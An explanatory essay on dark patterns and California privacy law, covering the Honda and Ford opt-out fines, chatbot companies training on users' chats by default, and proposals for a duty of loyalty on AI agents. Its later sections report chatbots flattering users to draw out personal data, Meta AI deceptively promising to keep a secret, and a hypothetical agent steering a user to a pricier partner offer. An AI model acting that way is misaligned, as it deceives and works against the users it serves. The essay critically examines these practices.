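They also favor letting people avoid the forms. In January 2026 California opened the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), through which a resident can send a single deletion and opt-out request to every registered broker. More than 300,000 people had used it by the summer, and brokers had to start processing the requests in August. This level of use suggests that many people want to opt out when it is easy, though the total doesn't indicate how many had tried the brokers' own forms and given up.

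### Reports from the public

Jasmine McNealy, a University of Florida professor, and the technologist Stephanie Nguyen launched the Dark Patterns Tip Line in May 2021. Consumer Reports hosted the project at first, and its *Introducing the Dark Patterns Tip Line* gives the initial collection period as May 19 to June 9. In November the site moved to Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab (Stanford PACS, 2021), where King helped run it.

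The Dark Patterns Tip Line form asked for the company, product and industry, and where researchers could try to recreate the experience, and it let people send screenshots. The Rita Allen Foundation, which supported the project, reported that the tip line received hundreds of examples in its first three weeks, from roundabout ways of canceling a gym membership to hidden fees in online shops. The team also conducted interviews about the harm people had suffered.

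Reports like these can help an investigator decide where to look, and a screenshot may preserve a design that the company later changes. But they can't measure how common dark patterns are. Nobody knows how many screens the contributors saw without reporting anything, and people who hear about a tip line probably differ from those who don't. A popular site will also attract more reports than an obscure one with a worse design. According to the Tip Line's *How We’ll Use Your Submission*, the team may leave duplicates out of the published collection, so a design that a thousand people reported could appear only once. Privacy dark patterns are probably also underreported, because people often don't notice them.

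### The fines against Honda and Ford

The California Privacy Protection Agency has fined two carmakers over their opt-out processes. Its *Order of Decision* (2025) adopted a settlement with American Honda Motor Co. on March 7, 2025. One allegation concerned the cookie tool on Honda's website. To refuse advertising cookies, visitors had to click a toggle and then confirm their choice, according to K&L Gates' *CPPA Announces Enforcement Action Against Automaker* (2025). They could accept all cookies by clicking "Allow All" once. The agency held that this difference broke its symmetry rule.

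Honda agreed to pay $632,500 without admitting liability. Besides its allegations about the cookie tool, the agency alleged that Honda required identity checks before opt-outs and made it too hard for people to have an agent act for them. According to Kelley Drye's *CPPA Drives Home Enforcement Priorities in CCPA Settlement with Honda*, $382,500 of the fine was for violating the rights of 153 consumers, at $2,500 each. The order doesn't explain the other $250,000, so the amount Honda paid for the extra click is unknown.

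A commentator in the National Law Review accepted that this was the law but called the objection to two clicks instead of one "absurd". The criticism would have some force if the agency had needed to prove a substantial effect, since one more click may not have changed many people's choices. Under the symmetry rule, however, the agency only had to show that one choice took more clicks than the other.

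Honda's cookie tool came from OneTrust, a company that sells privacy compliance software. Tran and colleagues' audit had found asymmetric choices on 24 websites, about 21 of which used OneTrust, going by their percentages. HuffPost, one of the 24, required one click to allow everything and two to refuse. Websites can customize the software, so the vendor isn't necessarily to blame. But a company can evidently get an unlawful design by installing a standard product, which is a practical argument for a test that doesn't depend on intent.

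The Ford case, a year later, was more clearly about a single obstacle, since Ford required people to verify their email address before it would process their opt-out requests. Bloomberg Government's *Ford Fined in California Privacy Agency Connected Car Probe* (2026) dates the practice from July 2023 to March 2024. California's rules forbid this requirement because a company doesn't need to know who someone is to stop selling their data. The California Privacy Protection Agency announced a $375,703 fine in *Ford to Change Practices, Pay Fine for Adding Unnecessary Friction* (2026). Ford also had to provide an easy opt-out with minimal steps and audit the tracking technology on its website. It did not acknowledge wrongdoing, according to Mondaq.

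Ford's records come closer than the Honda click count to showing an effect on real people. Some customers submitted an opt-out request but didn't complete the email step, so Ford kept treating them as if they had never asked. Ford processed those requests after the agency began investigating. But the records don't show how many other people expected the extra step and never started a request.

### Where the evidence agrees

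About a quarter of the websites in Tran's audit and more than a third of data brokers required identity checks that the law forbids, and both carmakers paid fines in cases that involved such checks. These checks plausibly affect what people do, since even mild obstacles changed people's behavior in the experiments.

But none of this evidence measures how many Californians gave up a choice because of a particular company's privacy screen. The experiments used invented services, and the auditors deliberately continued past obstacles that might have stopped an ordinary user. A regulator could learn much of this by demanding companies' own A/B test results or by testing their screens against simpler ones. It would also need to check what happens to the data afterward, because a company can promptly confirm an opt-out and still sell the user's data.

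## Chatbot conversations used for AI training by default

Companies that run AI chatbots can keep what people type into them and use it to train later models. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), King and four Stanford colleagues, including Klyman, examined how six US companies handle these chats. They concluded that all six appear to train on customers' chats by default, unless the customer opts out. Some customers seem to have no way to opt out.

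### What the six companies disclose

The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, which by some estimates together had nearly 90 percent of the US chatbot market. The researchers started with each company's main privacy policy as of May 2025 and followed its links to narrower policies and help pages. They also opened an account with each chatbot and collected the documents they found there, bringing the total to 28.

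They coded these documents by hand, marking passages about practices such as retention or data sharing. Most of their categories came from the CCPA, and they added new ones for AI training. A second team member reviewed each person's coding.

| Company and chatbot | Trains on chats by default | Way to opt out | Keeps chats indefinitely | Users under 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Nova) | Yes, going by a notice in the chat window | Not specified | Yes | Unclear |
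| Anthropic (Claude) | Yes, since September 2025 | Yes | No: 30 days for users who opt out, otherwise five years | No accounts |
| Google (Gemini) | Yes | Unclear | No: 18 months by default, three years for chats that people review | Trains on teenagers' chats only if they opt in |
| Meta (Meta AI) | Yes | No clear route | Yes | Accounts from 13, no separate rule on training |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | Yes | Yes | No | Accounts, but no training on their chats |
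| OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Accounts from 13, no separate rule on training |

The finding that all six companies train on chats by default combines policies from two dates. In May 2025 Anthropic trained on chats only if the user had opted in, and it reversed that default in September, shortly before the article came out. Amazon's written policies did not mention AI training, so the researchers relied on the notice in Nova's chat window, but their summary table lists Amazon's default as "Not Specified".

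The article contradicts itself in a few other places. According to the text, Google offers no clear way to opt out, but according to the summary table it does. The text also says that every company keeps some chats indefinitely, mostly for safety investigations or quality checks, but the table lists only Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as doing so. Both could be true if the other three companies keep only special categories of chats indefinitely. Amazon accepts users from age 13 according to the text, but no minors according to the table.

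The researchers also concluded that four companies appear to train on children's chats. Google is presumably one of them, but it asks teenagers to opt in first. For Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, the researchers inferred this from the lack of a separate rule for minors.

The evidence is firmer on business customers, whose chats the companies typically leave out of training. OpenAI, for example, excludes organizations' chats unless they opt in. King and colleagues describe this as a two-tiered system, in which businesses get privacy by default while consumers have to ask for it and may not be able to get it. This difference also suggests that companies can offer a private default when customers have the bargaining power to insist on it.

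A study of policies can't establish what happens to the data. A company might rarely use its stated right to train on chats, or might remove personal details without saying so in its policy. Only Microsoft said it removes names, phone numbers and other identifiers before training. Where a company wrote that it "may" train on some kind of data, the researchers assumed that it does unless it explicitly ruled this out. This assumption is sensible for a user deciding what to type, but a regulator would need the company's records to determine what it does.

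The default had not changed by the spring of 2026. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026), in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, a report for the nonprofit Center for Democracy & Technology, described training as a setting that is "on" by default and found that Meta AI still did not let users opt out. Meta had also begun using chats to target ads on its social networks, and OpenAI was testing ads that draw on the conversation, according to King and Saade (2026) in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*. According to Stanford HAI, King told the Washington Post in August 2026 that people can't be sure a chat is totally private unless they use a temporary chat mode in a browser that isn't tracking them.

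Opting out of training doesn't necessarily stop these other uses. In Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* (2025), King imagined someone asking a chatbot for heart-friendly recipes. The company infers that the person has a health problem, the person sees ads for medication, and the inference may eventually reach an insurer. King called the scenario realistic but did not say her team had observed it. The scenario depends on the company profiling its users, which it could do without training a model on their chats.

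### Whether the default is a dark pattern

The argument that training by default is a dark pattern rests mainly on users' tendency to leave default settings unchanged, which is especially strong when a setting controls something they can't see, such as where their data goes. King and colleagues support this with general research on defaults, but they have no figures on how many chatbot users change the training setting or how many would agree to training if a company asked them directly.

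The companies also spread their disclosures over several documents. The researchers needed six to work out OpenAI's practices, and they found that nearly every company disclosed some practices in a secondary document but not in its main privacy policy. Some of the secondary documents were easier to read and closer to the chat window, so they may have helped people who found them. But companies usually email customers about major changes to the main policy and not about changes to the other documents, so a customer could miss an important change.

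OpenAI labels the setting "Improve the model for everyone". King and colleagues argue that this wording, which appeals to the common good rather than the user's own benefit, is designed to make people feel guilty about refusing. They call this "guilt-shaming", a term from a 2018 paper co-written by Colin Gray, the state's expert in the Arizona case.

This is the least convincing part of their case. The label doesn't insult people who refuse, as confirmshaming does, and the chats may well improve the model. The researchers didn't test how users react to the label. Hoffman's objection to Gray's categories applies here too. OpenAI could settle the matter by randomly showing some users a plainer label, such as "Use my chats for training".

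Users can also lose data by opting out. Joshi and colleagues cite a researcher who turned off ChatGPT's "data consent" option and lost two years of work because the system deleted the chat history. They classify this as coercion. If other users also have to choose between their records and their privacy, opting out is harder than the simple switch makes it appear.

Microsoft says that training on more varied conversations helps its models serve regional languages, cultures and topics, and Meta says that sharing information among its companies supports innovation. Customers' chats are also commercially valuable because developers have already scraped most of the English-language text they can find on the web. King and colleagues object that the companies present this use of chats as good for everyone without mentioning the risks to users.

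One of those risks is memorization, in which a model reproduces parts of its training data word for word. Researchers have demonstrated it with text from the web. In her testimony to Congress, King argued that memorization becomes more serious as companies train on chats, which reveal more about a person's state of mind.

### Whether California law requires consent

King and colleagues argue that the default conflicts with the principle of consent, but not that it breaks California law. The following analysis of the statute and regulations is not theirs.

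The CPRA's dark pattern rule only voids consent, so a challenge to training by default has to start from another rule that requires consent. The rules on selling and sharing data let adults opt out and require an opt-in for children under 16. They probably don't apply here, because a company that trains its own model on its customers' chats is not selling the chats or sharing them for advertising across sites.

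The limit on purposes is more promising. The California Privacy Protection Agency (2022) said in explaining its draft regulations that the CPRA restricts uses of personal information that are inconsistent with consumers' expectations unless the consumer explicitly consents. Under § 7002 of the regulations, a business needs consent for any purpose that consumers would not reasonably expect and that is not compatible with the context in which it collected the data. Prighter's *Restrictions on the Collection and Use of Personal Information* reprints the section, which includes the example of a company that collects data for cloud storage and then uses it to develop an unrelated facial recognition service, a purpose weakly linked to the first.

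Training falls somewhere between that example and ordinary maintenance. Most people probably expect a company to study chats to fix errors, and training the next version of the same chatbot is close to that. They are less likely to expect a company to use a conversation about a medical test to build a separate product. Anthropic would have had particular difficulty if it had trained on chats from when it promised not to without permission.

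Clear disclosure can influence what people reasonably expect, so putting the information in a secondary document would count against a company. But if the purpose is incompatible, disclosure isn't enough. According to a JD Supra summary of the agency's reasoning, only a true opt-in can fix the problem.

If the law requires consent, training by default violates it even without the dark pattern rule, because leaving a preset switch unchanged is not the specific, informed agreement that the statute demands. There is no consent for the rule to void if the law doesn't require any. The rule would therefore matter mainly where a company asks permission.

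The symmetry rule enforced against Honda probably doesn't apply either. It covers consent and requests to exercise CCPA rights, and the statute contains no general right to opt out of AI training. It does let consumers limit the use of sensitive information, such as health data (Justia, *Consumers’ Right to Limit Use and Disclosure of Sensitive Personal Information*, 2022). But users have to invoke that right themselves, and a chatbot company would surely rely on one of its exceptions, which covers work to improve or upgrade a company's own service.

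A regulator might have a stronger case under another part of § 7002, which requires any use of personal information to be reasonably necessary and proportionate to its purpose, even when the consumer has consented. Microsoft's policy of removing identifiers before training suggests that a less intrusive method is practical. A competitor that trains on medical conversations with the names left in would have to justify keeping them.

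Training on chatbot conversations by default probably does not breach the CPRA's dark pattern rule on its own, but it could breach the law's purpose and proportionality limits. Much would depend on what ordinary users expect when they type into a chatbot, which a regulator could find out with a survey.

### King's proposals to Congress

King presented her findings to a House subcommittee on November 18, 2025. In her testimony, *Safeguarding Data Privacy and Well-Being for AI Chatbot Users* (King, 2025), she asked Congress to stop companies from enrolling users in training by default. She also wanted companies to remove personal information from any chats they train on and exclude entire chats about sensitive subjects such as health. Under her proposal, every platform would have to offer temporary chats.

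She also proposed that chatbots have to meet basic privacy and safety design requirements, which could include limits on the length and frequency of sessions. Under her proposals, companies would publish standardized measures of harm, including users' own reports, and give vetted researchers more access to chatbot training data.

That access would let outsiders check whether companies really remove personal details, which reading their policies cannot establish. But it would also expose people's private conversations to more strangers. Reporting requirements need penalties for noncompliance. King cited California's requirement to publish figures on privacy requests as an imperfect model, and her later study found that few data brokers fully complied with it.

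In their April 2026 brief, King and Saade repeat the call for an opt-in and are more specific about the drawbacks of privacy measures. The only certain way to remove someone's data from a finished model is to retrain the model without it, which is currently extremely expensive. Withdrawing permission after training may therefore have little effect, which is a strong reason to ask for it beforehand. Differential privacy, a technique that adds statistical noise to hide individual records, can make models less accurate. Companies may also object that publishing their data sources would reveal trade secrets.

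California already has a weaker disclosure law, AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data but has no specific enforcement provisions. According to King and Saade, developers responded with short, vague reports that may technically comply.

An opt-in would presumably leave companies with far fewer chats, and people who agree may differ from those who don't, which lends some support to Microsoft's argument about variety. King and Saade do not estimate how much worse the models would become. Companies could measure this by training similar models with and without consumer chats, and the results would help Congress judge whether the gain in quality is worth the loss of privacy.

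An opt-in law would also make California's dark pattern rule apply much more often. Companies would need consent from millions of people, so they would have a strong incentive to design their requests to get it. A performance-based standard would be well suited to those requests.

### When the chatbot does the persuading

In a 2021 interview with Stanford HAI, King warned about designs that are "dark by design" when discussing models that generate and test ads or screens. With a chatbot, the conversation itself can influence what people disclose. King said in the interview that the problem with manipulative algorithms is what companies optimize them to do.

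King applied this idea to chatbots in her testimony to the subcommittee. She said they are excessively flattering and agreeable by design, because companies have inherited social media's business model of maximizing engagement. Longer conversations give a company more data, and their human-like quality encourages people to reveal more.

The claim has several steps, and some have better evidence than others. To show that people disclose sensitive information, King cited news reports about private chats that had become public. These reports show that people tell chatbots intimate things, but not that flattery causes them to. People may confide in a chatbot because it is useful, or because no other person seems to be listening. An experiment could test the effect of flattery by randomly assigning people to a flattering or a neutral version of a chatbot and counting the personal details they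 reveal.

Joshi and colleagues describe how such manipulation might look. They reviewed existing research on dark patterns and identified 37 that could apply to chatbots, in five groups that range from data exploitation to false emotional connection. King commented on a draft. The resulting taxonomy doesn't measure how common any pattern is. Joshi's team also tried some prompts but treats the replies as illustrations, since a chatbot may answer differently the next time.

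In one test, they told Meta AI that they wanted to share a secret. The chatbot replied that the secret was safe and, when asked to promise, answered, "Cross my heart, won't tell a soul". Yet contractors who reviewed Meta's chats had told reporters that they routinely saw information identifying users. The chatbot's reply is close to ordinary deception, whether or not anyone at Meta intended it.

Their furniture example is much less clear. When a user sought advice on a design style, ChatGPT and Claude asked about the room's dimensions, the user's budget and the existing furniture. Joshi and colleagues label this "Privacy Zuckering", a pattern that gets people to share more than they intended, though they accept that such questions can be helpful. A human decorator would ask the same things. To distinguish help from data extraction, a researcher would need to know whether the answers improved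 the advice and what the company did with them.

It is also uncertain how the law applies to chatbots. A standard based on effect rather than intent suits them, because a developer may never have planned a manipulative reply. But California defines a dark pattern as a "user interface", and it isn't obvious that a sentence generated for one person counts as part of an interface. There may also be no fixed screen to inspect, so a regulator would have to test many conversations and measure how often manipulative replies occur.

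### A duty of loyalty for AI agents

An AI agent can compare prices, log in to accounts and buy things on a person's behalf, often without showing the options it rejected. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) gives the example of a user who wants an item for less than $500. The agent finds it for $425 and for $450 but picks the $450 offer because the agent's company has a deal with the seller, and the user may never learn about the cheaper one.

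Disclosure alone won't solve this, argue Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*. They want Congress to impose a duty of loyalty on the companies that develop agents or offer them to users, like the duty a lawyer owes a client. It would apply only to tasks that a user has delegated, starting with regulated fields such as health care and finance. Companies would have to:

- disclose commercial relationships that could influence the agent
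- not steer users toward their own products or partners in ways that materially harm the user's interests
- get informed consent before using data from the agent's work for anything else, including advertising and model training
- get the user's approval before certain high-stakes actions

The third obligation would end training by default on data that an agent gathers within the scope of the duty. Unlike the FTC's unfairness test, the duty would not depend on injury. A lawyer who exploits a client's information, for example, breaches the duty of loyalty even if the client is not harmed.

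Enforcement would be difficult. Genasci Smith and colleagues concede that users usually can't see a breach and that each one may do them little harm, so private lawsuits would not be enough. Kolt (2026) questions more broadly whether incentives, monitoring and enforcement would work well on agents that make uninterpretable decisions at great speed and scale. The brief partly addresses this by placing the duty on companies, because an investigator can look for a referral fee in a contract without understanding how the model chose a hotel. Disloyalty would be harder to prove if the agent had learned to favor a partner without being instructed to.

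The proposal still depends on consent for training and for high-stakes actions. If the agent itself asks for that consent in conversation, the user faces the same risk of manipulation as before.

### The FTC's 2026 inquiry

The FTC has opened an investigation that may cover some of these practices. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and had reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Axios reported later that month that the agency was demanding testimony from Anthropic executives and had sent similar demands to people at other AI companies.

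The request for privacy policies covers the kind of document that King and colleagues studied. But it isn't clear from the reports whether the FTC is examining training by default, guilt-shaming or flattery that draws out personal information. If a company has accurately disclosed that it trains on chats, the agency would have trouble calling the default deceptive unless the disclosure was too hard to find. It could instead argue that the practice is unfair, but it would then have to prove injury.

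If the FTC can prove that a company misled customers about their data, it can order the company to delete both the data and the models built with it, as it has done before. King and Saade think this could apply to chats if a developer used them in ways it had not specified when it collected them. Genasci Smith and colleagues wrote in August 2026 that it was unclear which practices involving agents the FTC would consider unfair. The 2024 AI cases they cite were about exaggerated marketing, such as DoNotPay's claims for its "AI lawyer", not about agents that work against their users.
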